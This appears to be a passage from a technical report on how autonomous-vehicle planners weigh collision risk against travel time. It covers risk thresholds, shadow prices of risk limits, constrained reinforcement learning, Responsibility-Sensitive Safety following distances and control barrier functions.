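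The running example has the same problem. Suppose a death reduces utility by 10 and a saved minute on its own adds 0.000001, but the total value of saved minutes never reaches 10. On one trip, the fast setting gains 0.000001 and adds an expected loss of 0.0000001, so the gain is ten times the loss. Over 100 million trips, it causes one more expected death, a loss of 10, and the saved minutes are worth less than that. A developer would therefore choose the fast setting when judging each trip separately, but the slow one when judging them all together.

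Lee-Stronach rejects both always counting acts separately and always counting them together. If acts always counted separately, a donor could do more good by paying in instalments, because each instalment would start again at the full value. Always counting them together would let unrelated past cures reduce the value of curing a headache today. The rule sketched in the thesis instead counts acts together when they affect the competing claims of the same people. Repeated neglect of someone whose life is at risk then accumulates, even if different people benefit each time.

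For a robotaxi fleet, that might mean adding up the risk that all passing cars impose on a child who lives on a busy shortcut, whoever the passengers are. It would not require adding her risk to that of a stranger across the city. A developer would need to know how much risk each person bears, which a collision probability for each trip does not show.

### Negligible because abnormal

*How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) keeps Lee-Stronach's ranked values but argues that no threshold based on probability gives stable answers. In one example, a person can relieve a friend's headache with a pill drawn at random from a pile of 10 million. The person may ignore any risk of death below 1 in 5 million. If one pill is poisoned, the risk is 1 in 10 million, so the person may hand over a pill. If ten are poisoned, the risk is 1 in a million, which seems too high. But each poisoned pill has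 a 1-in-10-million chance of being drawn, so someone who lists the ten as separate outcomes can ignore them all.

Grouping outcomes that are equally bad doesn't fix this. If the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two people and so on, the outcomes are not equally bad and have to be listed separately. The threshold would then forbid handing over a pill in the original case but permit it in this more dangerous one. Listing every outcome separately fails too, because each harmless pill also has a 1-in-10-million chance of being the one handed over, so every outcome falls below the threshold and nothing is left to evaluate.

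Lee-Stronach's odds-based threshold always keeps at least the most probable outcome, so it can't eliminate every outcome. But Smith shows that the results still depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. For example, someone could divide a trip's safe outcomes by the exact arrival time and the position of every other car until a fatal collision was the most probable single outcome. A planner divides risk in a similar way when it splits a trip into about 6,000 choices, each with a tiny share of the total risk.

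Smith therefore defines a negligible risk by how abnormal the outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car has a fatal accident on a short trip to the pharmacy, something unusual must have happened, such as the brakes failing or someone running out in front of the car. If the driver was drunk, the accident needs less explanation. Drawing a poisoned pill from the pile needs none, however large the pile is, because every pill is an equally normal draw.

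Degrees of abnormality are whole numbers starting at 0, where 0 means entirely normal. They combine by a different rule from probabilities:

abnormality(A or B) = the smaller of abnormality(A) and abnormality(B)

Dividing an outcome into parts therefore can't make all of it negligible, because at least one part is as normal as the whole. The decision-maker may drop outcomes above a chosen degree of abnormality, adjust the probabilities of the rest, and compare the options by their ranked values. Smith proves that dividing outcomes further eventually stops changing the results, which no probability threshold can guarantee.

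This approach handles some driving cases well. A child running out from between stopped cars is normal outside a school at drop-off time, though it might be abnormal on an empty road at midnight. A planner using this approach would therefore have to count the risk near the school even if it were numerically tiny, which fits the question that federal investigators raised about the robotaxi in Santa Monica. But under strict priority, slowing down to lower the risk to the child would outrank avoiding any delay, so the car would crawl past the school or avoid the street.

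Known failure rates create a similar problem. Suppose engineers have measured that a camera misses a pedestrian at random in one frame out of a billion. A miss may then need no more explanation than drawing a poisoned pill, and if so, the resulting collision is never negligible. A defender could reply that a missed pedestrian does need explaining, but somebody has to decide whether it does, and abnormality is much harder to measure than a crash rate.

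Smith also acknowledges that a highly probable outcome can be abnormal enough to ignore. A stricter threshold could avoid this when the stakes are high, and the theory permits people to ignore abnormal outcomes but doesn't require them to. Smith still calls the possibility troubling and leaves it for later work. The problem is hard to avoid with a fleet of cars.

### A one-in-a-million risk, taken a million times

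Suppose a manoeuvre has a 1-in-a-million chance of causing a collision, and a fleet performs it a million times. If the collisions are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

The expected number of collisions is exactly one. If a shared software fault made collisions cluster, the chance of at least one would be lower, but the expected number would stay the same.

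On Smith's account, "at least one collision somewhere in the fleet" is exactly as abnormal as the most normal of the individual collisions. If each collision is abnormal enough to ignore, the operator may also ignore the possibility that at least one occurs. This avoids Huemer's inconsistency between single acts and combinations, but it lets the operator ignore an outcome that is probable, and practically certain after ten million manoeuvres.

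With a probability threshold, the answer depends on the unit the threshold applies to. The table gives the chance of at least one fatal collision at the two settings in the running example, assuming a fleet of 10,000 cars that each make 10,000 ten-minute trips a year.

| Unit | Slow setting | Fast setting |
|---|---|---|
| One planning choice | 3 in a trillion | 5 in a trillion |
| One trip | 2 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million |
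| One car for a year | 2 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| The fleet for a year | 86% | 95% |

If the developer ignores any risk below 1 in a million, and applies that threshold to a single choice or a single trip, both settings fall below it. The planner then picks the fast setting, however little time it saves, so a rule meant to put safety first ignores safety in most routine driving. If the threshold applies to the risk for a car or a fleet over a year, both settings exceed it. The planner then picks the slow setting, and would rank staying parked above both.

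Applying the threshold per manoeuvre makes the result depend on how engineers divide up the driving. A lane change with a risk of 1.5 in a million is forbidden if it counts as one manoeuvre but allowed if it counts as two, drifting to the line and then crossing it. The threshold also doesn't limit how many permitted risks the car takes.

A per-trip risk threshold is easier to defend to passengers, who choose one trip at a time and can compare its risk with other things they do, but harder to defend to people outside the car, who encounter many trips. It also allows the same risk on a two-mile trip as on a 200-mile one, and a passenger could double the allowed risk by stopping halfway.

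If the threshold applies **per vehicle**, two identical cars on the same street may have to drive differently. The car that took more risks in the morning has less of its risk allowance left in the afternoon, so its passengers get a slower ride and pedestrians are safer around it. Huemer found the same oddity with juries, where the standard of proof depended on whom the jurors had previously convicted.

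A **fleet-wide** threshold fits the developer's decision, since one version of the software drives every car. But how a car may drive then depends on the size of the company. Suppose the limit is a 5% chance of a fatal collision per year. A company with 100 cars has a 3% chance over its million trips at the fast setting, so it may use that setting. The company with 10,000 cars may not. It could get around the limit by splitting into 100 companies, without making any street safer. If the limit covered all operators together, each new competitor would force the others to slow down.

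No value of the fleet threshold is both cautious and usable. To keep the large fleet's yearly chance of a death at 1%, each trip could carry a risk of at most about 1 in 10 billion, 1/200 of the slow trip's risk.

The threshold could instead limit the risk to each **person exposed**, broadly in line with Lee-Stronach's idea of adding up repeated neglect. This protects the child on the shortcut no matter who owns the cars. Huemer objects to such limits with an example from war. Under a rule that no innocent person may face more than a 10% risk of being killed, a soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent. But the soldier may destroy one of ten cities of a million people each, chosen at random, because each inhabitant faces only a 10% risk.

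The same problem arises in driving. Under a limit of 1 in a million per person per year, a fleet could impose a risk of 0.9 in a million on each of 10 million people, leading to nine expected deaths, but it could not impose a risk of 2 in a million on one road worker and none on anyone else. A limit per person is a reasonable way to protect against unfair concentrations of risk, but it can't be the only safety rule.

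Huemer recommends giving up strict priority and multiplying each probability by a finite weight, as a weighted sum does. The results add up across trips, so the answer no longer depends on whether trips are evaluated singly or together. At the official US values, the fast setting gains 33 cents and costs 14 cents on one trip, or gains $33 million and costs $14 million over 100 million trips, so it is better either way. Finite weights also mean that enough saved minutes outweigh a death, which people who give safety strict priority deny.

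## Limits on risk and the exchange rate they imply

With Huemer's finite weights, a developer has to decide how many minutes of travel time a death is worth. Many developers would rather set a limit on the risk of a trip and have the planner minimise travel time within it. They then don't have to state an exchange rate between minutes and deaths, but the limit still implies one wherever it slows the car down, and that rate differs from road to road.

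### Limits on a probability and limits on an average

A chance constraint limits the probability that something goes wrong. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) writes it as

Pr(the vehicle stays within its safe region throughout) ≥ 1 − R

where the user picks R. One plan can contain several such limits. In an example with an aircraft, the chance of failing to complete the planned activities must stay below 1%, and the chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone below 0.0001%.

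In another example, a racing driver wants to finish as early as possible with less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Within that limit, the driver finishes sooner with a wide margin on the straights and a narrow one at the corner than with the same margin throughout, because a given amount of risk saves more time at the corner. Boole's inequality lets a planner divide up the 0.1%. The chance that at least one thing goes wrong is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so any set of smaller limits that adds up to 0.1% keeps the risk for the whole race within 0.1%.

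In reinforcement learning, limits usually apply to averages. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) defines a constrained Markov decision process with several rewards, where the software maximises the expected total of one while keeping the expected totals of the others above fixed thresholds. For a car, the main reward could be minus one per second of travel, and another could be minus one per collision.

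A chance constraint fits this form, because the probability of a crash is the average of a quantity that equals 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) writes the probability of failure as an average in this way to solve problems that limit that probability.

Developers also have to choose what to limit, since a cap on collision probability alone ignores severity. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* compares several measures of risk on the same four trajectories. One combination of measure and threshold amounts to capping the collision probability at 0.1%, and other combinations rank a different trajectory first.

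### The multiplier as a price

The standard way to minimise time within a limit is to turn the limit into a penalty. If T is the travel time, p the risk and R the limit, the planner minimises the Lagrangian

L = T + λ × (p − R)

where λ, the multiplier, is a number that the software adjusts. If the resulting risk is above R, the software raises λ and plans again. If the risk is below R, it lowers λ, though never below zero. Since λ × R is the same for every option, the planner is really minimising T + λ × p. This is the weighted sum from earlier in the report, with λ as the trade-off rate.

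Suppose a car drives 10 km along a main road, and that its risk of a fatal collision grows with the fourth power of its speed. At 50 km/h the trip takes 0.2 hours and the risk is 5 in 100 million, which is also the limit. The search for the multiplier might go like this:

| Multiplier (years of travel time per death) | Best speed | Risk per 100 million trips | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59 km/h | 9.7 | raise the multiplier |
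| 200 | 45 km/h | 3.2 | lower the multiplier |
| 114 | 50 km/h | 5.0 | stop |

The final multiplier is the shadow price of the limit, meaning the time the car would save per unit of extra risk if the developer loosened the limit slightly. A limit 1% higher would let the car drive about 0.25% faster, because of the fourth power, and save about 0.25% of its travel time. In general, the shadow price is

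T / (4 × p) = 0.2 h / (4 × 0.00000005) = 1,000,000 hours per death,

or 114 years. The figure depends on the assumed exponent. If risk grew only with the square of speed, the same limit would have a shadow price of 228 years, because each bit of extra risk would buy twice as much time.

A regulator can compare this exchange rate with others. At the official American rate, a death equals about 80 years of travel time, and the car would drive at about 54 km/h. The limit is therefore somewhat stricter than the official rate, which no one could tell from "5 in 100 million" alone.

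Ono and Williams (2009), in *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*, call the multiplier the "price of risk" and use it to coordinate several vehicles under one limit. In their example, a water tanker and a reconnaissance aircraft fight a forest fire, and the chance of losing either must stay below 0.1%. Both do their jobs better at low altitude. The software sets a price, each aircraft calculates how much risk it would take at that price, and the software raises the price if the total exceeds the limit. The tanker ends up with most of the risk because it gains more from flying low.

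Finding the price can take longer than planning all the vehicles together. With eight vehicles, raising or lowering the price in proportion to the excess demand took 798 seconds, compared with 319 seconds for planning them together. Another search method took 38 seconds.

If the limit doesn't affect the car's behaviour, the shadow price is zero. In traffic that keeps the car to 40 km/h, its risk on the main road is only 2 in 100 million, and a looser limit would save no time. A planner that minimises time alone would then accept any manoeuvre that saved a second, as long as total risk stayed below the limit of 5 in 100 million. A pure limit puts no value on reducing risk below the limit, so most planners that use one also penalise risk.

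### The same limit on two roads

Suppose the car also makes 10 km trips through residential streets. These are nearly eight times as dangerous as the main road at the same speed, so the car must slow to 30 km/h to meet the same limit. The trip takes 20 minutes, and the shadow price is about 1.67 million hours, or 190 years, per death.

Because the two rates differ, driving slightly slower on the main road and slightly faster in the streets could save time with the same expected number of deaths. The table compares the single limit with two alternatives, assuming equal numbers of trips on both routes, and gives risks per 100 million trips.

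| Rule | Main road | Residential streets |
|---|---|---|
| Same limit | 50 km/h, risk 5.0, 114 years per death | 30 km/h, risk 5.0, 190 years per death |
| Same rate of 114 years | 50 km/h, risk 5.0, 114 years per death | 33 km/h, risk 7.5, 114 years per death |
| Same total risk, least total time | 47 km/h, risk 4.0, 151 years per death | 31 km/h, risk 6.0, 151 years per death |

A fixed limit keeps the risk constant and lets the exchange rate vary, while a fixed weight does the reverse. The last row has the same total risk as the first but divides it so that both routes have the same exchange rate. Compared with the first row, each trip takes 42 seconds longer on the main road and 54 seconds less through the streets. Over 100 million trips on each route, passengers save about 38 years in total, and the expected number of deaths is still ten.

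But six of those deaths now happen on the residential streets and four on the main road, instead of five on each. The people who live on those streets could reasonably object. At any given speed, a car was already more dangerous there than on the main road, and the new rule adds a fifth to the risk from each trip to save time for the cars' passengers. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* argues that a car's decisions must take account of the risk each road user faces, which a sum over both routes does not do.

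Reducing inequality in risk can also raise total harm. In the doctoral thesis *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) ran different versions of a planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios and added up the harm from collisions, scoring each person's harm from 0 to 1. When the planner's risk term counted only total risk, harm to pedestrians and cyclists came to 1.58 and harm to all road users to 14.90. When it counted only the differences between road users' risks, harm to pedestrians and cyclists fell to 0.89, but total harm rose to 20.24. The comparison is between people in the same scene rather than on different roads, but equality and total harm conflict in the same way. A survey of 247 people, who were not representative of the public, led to weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for the worst possible harm and 0.12 for equality.

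A limit gives no special protection against bad risk estimates. If the software underestimates the main road's risk by half, a planner with the fixed limit speeds up until the true risk is 10 in 100 million. A planner with a fixed exchange rate of 114 years also speeds up, but only until the true risk is 8.7 in 100 million, because it still weighs part of the added danger against the time saved.

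### Why efficient policies imply a rate

A developer might reply that 114 years is only a by-product of the limit, and that a cleverer rule could avoid having a rate at all. There is a strong argument that no efficient way of driving can:

1. Every policy has an average risk and an average travel time, so it is a point on a graph of one against the other.
2. If the software may choose between policies at random, it can reach any point on the straight line between two of them. The fair coin between the slow and fast trips of the running example reached the midpoint.
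3. The set of reachable points therefore has no dents in its edge.
4. Through any efficient point on such an edge, we can draw a straight line that has the whole set on one side. The slope of the line gives a pair of weights, and the policy at that point has the lowest weighted sum for those weights.

If a developer chose an efficient policy, some weighted sum would also have ranked it first, whether the developer arrived at it through a limit, a rulebook or a moral theory.

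Paternain and colleagues prove a version of this for constrained decision processes. They describe a policy by the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation, with the future discounted. For any two policies, there is a third whose description and expected rewards are exactly the averages of theirs. This third policy makes its random choices along the way, so it doesn't need a coin toss before departure. Loosening a limit therefore brings diminishing returns, and some multiplier gives the weighted problem the same best value as the limited one. They conclude that limits and weights produce the same set of efficient policies.

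The proof requires some policy to have a risk strictly below the limit. Strict priority for safety sets the limit at the lowest risk that any policy can achieve, so no policy meets this requirement, and there may be no finite multiplier.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) likewise finds that software that may choose at random needs only the policies that are best under some set of weights. Without random choice, other policies can also be efficient.

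The slow overtake in the cyclist example, with risk 6 and delay 6, is one of these. A planner that must keep its risk at or below 6 and may not randomise will choose it, although no set of weights would lead a planner to do so. If the planner may randomise, it can wait 40% of the time and overtake at once 60% of the time, which keeps average risk at 6 and reduces average delay to 4. A planner makes thousands of choices per trip, so it can get much the same effect without randomising by taking the bolder option in some situations and the cautious one in others. Few passengers would like their car to choose at random, but ruling out randomisation is therefore a weak reply to the argument.

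### What the implied weights leave out

The weights that make a policy optimal may make other policies equally good. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that monitors two sites. From its base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. If it chooses between its two available moves by flipping a fair coin, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is the best it can do.

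Now try to produce the same behaviour with weights, giving the robot 1 point for each step at the base and w points for each step at a site:

- If w is below 1, the robot returns to base every other step, so the sites get half its time instead of two thirds.
- If w is above 1, the robot goes to one site and stays there.
- If w is exactly 1, every policy scores the same, including one that never visits the other site.

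If the sites have different weights, the robot neglects the one that is worth less. The required policy is optimal at w = 1, as the general argument implies, but a robot given only the weights has no reason to choose it over other optimal policies.

In the running example, a risk limit of 2.5 in 100 million has a shadow price of 190 years of travel time per death. At that rate, the slow trip, the fast trip and every mixture of them are equally good, so the rate alone doesn't determine how often the car should drive fast. The limit sets that at half the time.

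Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by adjusting the multiplier while the software is in use. The multiplier rises when the recent total misses its target and falls when there is room to spare. They prove that the long-run averages then meet the limits and that the main reward comes close to the best possible. A fleet that worked this way would switch between the slow and fast settings as its multiplier moved above and below 190 years. It would have to use estimated risk, because fatal crashes are too rare to guide the adjustments. It would also drive faster after a cautious week, which would be hard to explain to pedestrians crossing the road at that time.

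The implied weights also apply to only one environment. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the right weights depend on how the world responds to the software's actions, which developers usually don't know in advance. If a developer calculates the exchange rate of 114 years for the main road and uses it on residential streets, the risk there is 7.5 in 100 million, 50% above the limit. Paternain and colleagues agree that the link between limits and weights is far from simple, and that a limit is often much easier to specify.

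The equivalence can fail when developers don't trust their model of the road. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) covers software that must meet its limit under the worst of a range of possible models. In one small example, even the best multiplier leaves a gap between the weighted problem and the one with the limit. The gap disappears when the range contains only one model.

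A developer who sets a limit on risk still trades time for lives. On the main road, the car stops giving up time for safety at 114 years per death. But the argument shows only that an efficient policy fits some rate on that road, not that the developer holds the same rate everywhere, as a single utility with fixed weights would require. Someone who thinks every street deserves the same protection per trip can consistently accept both 114 and 190 years per death.

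### Maximum acceptable risk in a trajectory planner

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner combines a maximum acceptable risk with a weighted sum. They ask how much risk society will accept in exchange for mobility, and point out that speed limits already imply an answer. They propose no value for the maximum and leave it to social consensus.

Geisslinger's thesis shows what the maximum does on a rural road, where an automated car is stuck behind a slow scooter and lorries keep coming the other way. Without a maximum, the planner's score favours overtaking, and the planner accepts more risk the further the car falls below its target speed. A maximum of 1 in 10 million makes the overtaking trajectories invalid, so the car stays behind the scooter. The planner looks two seconds ahead. If it looked only one second ahead, it could not assess the danger of overtaking properly and might enter a situation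 that the maximum should have ruled out.

The limit does not depend on how long the car has been waiting. Suppose one overtake would save five minutes at a risk of 2 in 10 million, and another ten seconds at 0.9 in 10 million. The first saves about 48 years per unit of expected harm, compared with 3.5 for the second, but the limit forbids the first and may allow the second.

The thesis then tests several values of the maximum on the 2,000 scenarios, using a standard planner with no risk term in its score and an "ethical" planner that weighs risk. Average risk is the mean over all road users and all moments of the simulation.

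| Maximum acceptable risk | Average risk per 100,000, standard planner | Average risk per 100,000, ethical planner | Total harm, ethical planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.80 | 3.83 | 15.21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.29 | 3.38 | 14.13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.13 | 2.62 | 13.32 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.25 | 2.46 | 12.00 |
| 1 in a million | 8.63 | 2.48 | 12.73 |

An article on the same method, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), reports that lower limits can reduce risk, but in the table the standard planner's average risk rises again once the limit falls below 1 in 10,000. The standard planner's score has no risk term, so when every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner cannot select the least dangerous one. Weighing risk helped more than any limit did, since the ethical planner without a limit had about half the average risk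 of the standard planner with its best limit.

With the maximum risk set at 1 in 100,000, the ethical planner's average risk was 2.46 in 100,000. The average can be higher than the maximum because the planner may exceed the maximum when it has no valid trajectory, and a few very dangerous moments dominate the average. The maximum is therefore a poor guide to the risk people face. It also applies to a single short trajectory, so it can't be compared directly with a limit per trip.

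The simulations don't provide a shadow price either. The car's average speed rose slightly, from 8.68 to 8.75 metres per second, when the maximum risk was tightened from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, although a stricter limit should slow the car down. Geisslinger attributes this to the other road users, who follow fixed paths and don't react to the car, so that slowing down or stopping can cause a collision. A stricter limit would probably lengthen trips on a real road, but the increase can't be estimated from these results.

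### Learning a price for each situation

Recent work on constrained learning questions whether a car should have one risk limit for a whole drive. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the premise that "autonomous vehicles cannot risk collisions simply to minimize travel time", and argues that a single multiplier is unsuited to enforcing safety in every state. A limit on average risk can allow very high risk during a small part of the drive. Suppose a car spends 99% of its time on open roads and 1% outside schools, with an average limit of 1 unit of risk per minute. It could run 0.5 units per minute on the open roads and 50.5 outside the schools and still meet the limit.

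*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), on autonomous driving, sets out three ways to build a limit into learned software. The ordinary Lagrangian method trains the policy to minimise

−Q + λ × (Q_c − d)

where Q is the expected future reward, Q_c the expected future safety cost and d the limit. A method called Feasible Actor Critic replaces λ with λ(s), a multiplier that depends on the situation s. The software can then learn a high price outside a school and a price of zero on an empty road.

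The remaining design, a safety layer, corrects the policy's actions without changing the policy. It predicts the safety cost of each proposed action with a linear formula and, if the cost is too high, substitutes the closest action that meets the limit. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the predicted cost is 0.01 plus 0.02 times the acceleration, and the limit is 0.03. The layer reduces the acceleration to 1. It would make the same correction whether this delayed the passenger by a second or a minute, so the implied exchange rate between risk and time changes from one correction to the next.

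*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) also gives a driving planner a multiplier that varies with the situation, and uses it to measure how safe the situation is. Like a shadow price, the multiplier is zero when the car can easily meet the limit, is positive when the car can only just meet it, and grows without bound when no action can meet it. The software treats any value above a set threshold as infinite and then stops trading safety for progress.

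Separate multipliers lose the efficiency of a single rate, as the shared limit did on the two roads, but they keep a car from offsetting danger outside a school with caution elsewhere. The software also has to learn multipliers for many more situations, including rare ones with little training data. If pedestrians step out less often in the training simulator than on real streets, the learned multipliers will be too low, and the car will exceed its risk limit even though the software's own estimates show no breach.

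## Safety checks that can overrule the planner

A planner's risk estimates can be wrong, so many developers add a safety filter that doesn't depend on them. The planner proposes a command, usually an acceleration and a change in steering, that saves time and keeps passengers comfortable. The filter tests the command against a fixed condition and overrules the planner if the command fails.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) distinguishes three ways to do this. Action masking removes unverified actions before the planner chooses. Action replacement swaps a failed command for a verified one, such as full braking. Action projection changes a failed command to the nearest one that passes, like the safety layer in the previous section. A baseline in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026)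 checks a learned planner's actions in descending order of estimated value and executes the first that passes.

The safety check is a hard constraint, and the planner can choose the fastest command that passes it. The risk the planner accepts to save time therefore depends on how strict the check is.

### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a widely used set of such conditions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They assumed that the public would accept automated cars only if the death rate were about one per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate they cite. They wanted a proof of safety because demonstrating that rate on the road would take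 some 30 billion miles of driving, starting over after every change to the planning software.

The proof shows that the car won't cause a collision. It doesn't rule out every collision, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop others from driving into it. RSS turns the legal duty of care into five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a collision if you can do so without causing another.

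For the first rule, the filter takes in the speeds of both cars and the gap between them. It then assumes the worst reasonable case:

1. The front car, at speed v_f, brakes as hard as b_f and stops after v_f² / (2b_f).
2. The rear car, at speed v_r, takes a response time ρ to react and accelerates at a in the meantime. It covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
3. The rear car then brakes at b_r or harder and stops within (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r).

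The gap must cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

If this is negative, the required gap is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because b_r is smaller than b_f. After the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of at least 4 m/s² and front-car braking of at most 8 m/s². The required gap is

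10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m

When the gap falls below d, the rear car may use up its response time but must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A car that follows this rule from a safe start never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f and the rear car's sensors and brakes work. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms with a machine-checked proof that the rule prevents collisions along the lane. With several cars nearby, the filter calculates the highest acceleration each one allows and applies the lowest of these.

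RSS has a similar distance for sideways movement, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are too short. Cars can therefore drive side by side in neighbouring lanes.

RSS also assigns blame for a collision to whoever departed from the prescribed response. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that a departure sometimes helps other road users, in which case blaming the driver is a mistake.

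### Choosing "reasonable" parameters

The formula is exact, but its result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table keeps both cars at 20 m/s and the acceleration at 2 m/s².

| Response time | Own braking, at least | Front car's braking, at most | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| 0.8 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 50 m |
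| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | no limit | 65 m |

Assuming the car can brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 nearly halves the gap. If the road is wet and the car manages only 4 m/s², it can hit the stopped front car at 12 m/s (27 mph). Even with the longer gap of 40 m, the car can hit the front car at 6 m/s if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8.

A car that follows at 40 m instead of 22 m arrives only about a second later, because it drives at the same speed. The longer gap has a larger effect in dense traffic. If cars are 5 m long and all keep the longer gap, a lane carries about 1,600 cars an hour instead of 2,700. A car changing lanes needs a space of 86 m instead of 49 m if it must leave the same gap in front and behind.

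Suppose the shorter gap saves an average of 5 seconds per trip. At the official American rate of about 80 years of travel time per death, it is worth having only if it adds less than 2 in a billion to the chance of a fatal collision per trip. Whoever chooses between 4 and 6 m/s² for RSS accepts or rejects this trade, even without doing the calculation, so the check has a shadow price just as a limit on risk does.

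Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters balance soundness against usefulness. If the front car's braking had no assumed limit, the formula would treat every moving car as stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible. They think regulation should set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

Some researchers estimate the parameters from traffic instead. *SafeCast* (2025), a model that forecasts other vehicles' movements, uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways and infers braking limits from how the surrounding vehicles have driven, partly to avoid excessive caution. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) cites earlier work that chose the RSS distances from recorded driving. Parameters chosen this way reflect how recorded drivers behave, but a regulator might still want the car to prepare for rarer and more dangerous behavior.

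The engineering body IEEE published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. According to the working group's page, IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard lists, for a set of scenarios, the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider. It excludes errors in perception and prediction, and it doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe. A few months before publication, IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) had described the standard more ambitiously, as the only framework for acceptable risk.

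The standard therefore requires developers to make certain assumptions but largely lets them choose the numbers. A companion document from IEEE (2024) describes ways to find and validate values for a given situation. IEEE says that a 2025 amendment, which covers more scenarios and road users, "does not prescribe any specific on-road behaviors". Two developers could both comply even if one kept a gap of 22 m and the other 40 m.

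A few of the numbers come from law. IEEE's slides quote a German regulation that allows an automated car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using that limit would lengthen the 40 m gap to 45 m. The slides also quote a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping that counts any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The 22 m gap relies on braking at 6 m/s², so a car that kept it would have to make an emergency manoeuvre whenever the gap became too short.

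### Control barrier functions

RSS prescribes a response to danger, while a control barrier function limits how quickly the car may approach it. The function gives each situation a number h that is zero or more when the car is safe, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a required clearance. At every step, the filter looks for the command closest to the planner's that satisfies

h(next step) ≥ (1 − λ) × h(now)

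where λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the margin that the car may lose in one step. The filter needs the car's state, a model of how it responds to commands, and its limits on braking and steering. If it finds a suitable command at every step, h never becomes negative.

Often no such command exists. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s with 10 m of margin to a stationary obstacle, λ is 0.2, and each step lasts a tenth of a second. The car covers 2 m in the next step, exactly a fifth of its margin, so it passes the check. It then has 8 m left and may cover only 1.6 m in the following step, so it would have to slow to 16 m/s almost instantly, which no car can do. Even braking at 8 m/s², the car needed 25 m to stop, so the crash was already unavoidable when it passed the check.

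Xu and colleagues solve this problem with a filter that simulates every vehicle braking to a standstill along its route and uses the smallest margin on the way as h. With their braking limit of 6 m/s², the car in the example needs 33 m to stop, so the filter would have intervened before the margin shrank to 33 m. They prove that the filter always finds a safe command if collisions are avoidable at the start, the vehicles move exactly as modelled, and all of them cooperate and share their positions and routes without delay. Ordinary traffic doesn't meet the last condition, since pedestrians and human drivers don't broadcast their routes.

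The vehicle model matters even when the filter always finds a command. In an experiment in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), the filter still found a solution at every step without the constraint on tyre grip. But it could command more sideways acceleration than the tyres could deliver, and the lowest barrier value fell from +0.29 to −0.05, which is outside the learned safe set.

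### Verified fallback manoeuvres

A verified fallback is a plan for reaching a safe state, usually a standstill, that the software checks before the car needs it. When the planner proposes a new trajectory, the software adds a stop after its first part and tests whether the car would avoid a collision whatever other road users might do. If so, the car drives the first part and stores the new stop; otherwise, it carries out the stop it stored last time.

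A safety check takes as inputs the car's state, the map and a set of possible movements for everyone nearby. The car always has a verified way to stop, as long as other people's movements fall within the predicted set and the model covers the car's own movements. The emergency manoeuvre in Halder and colleagues' planner can be a fallback of this kind.

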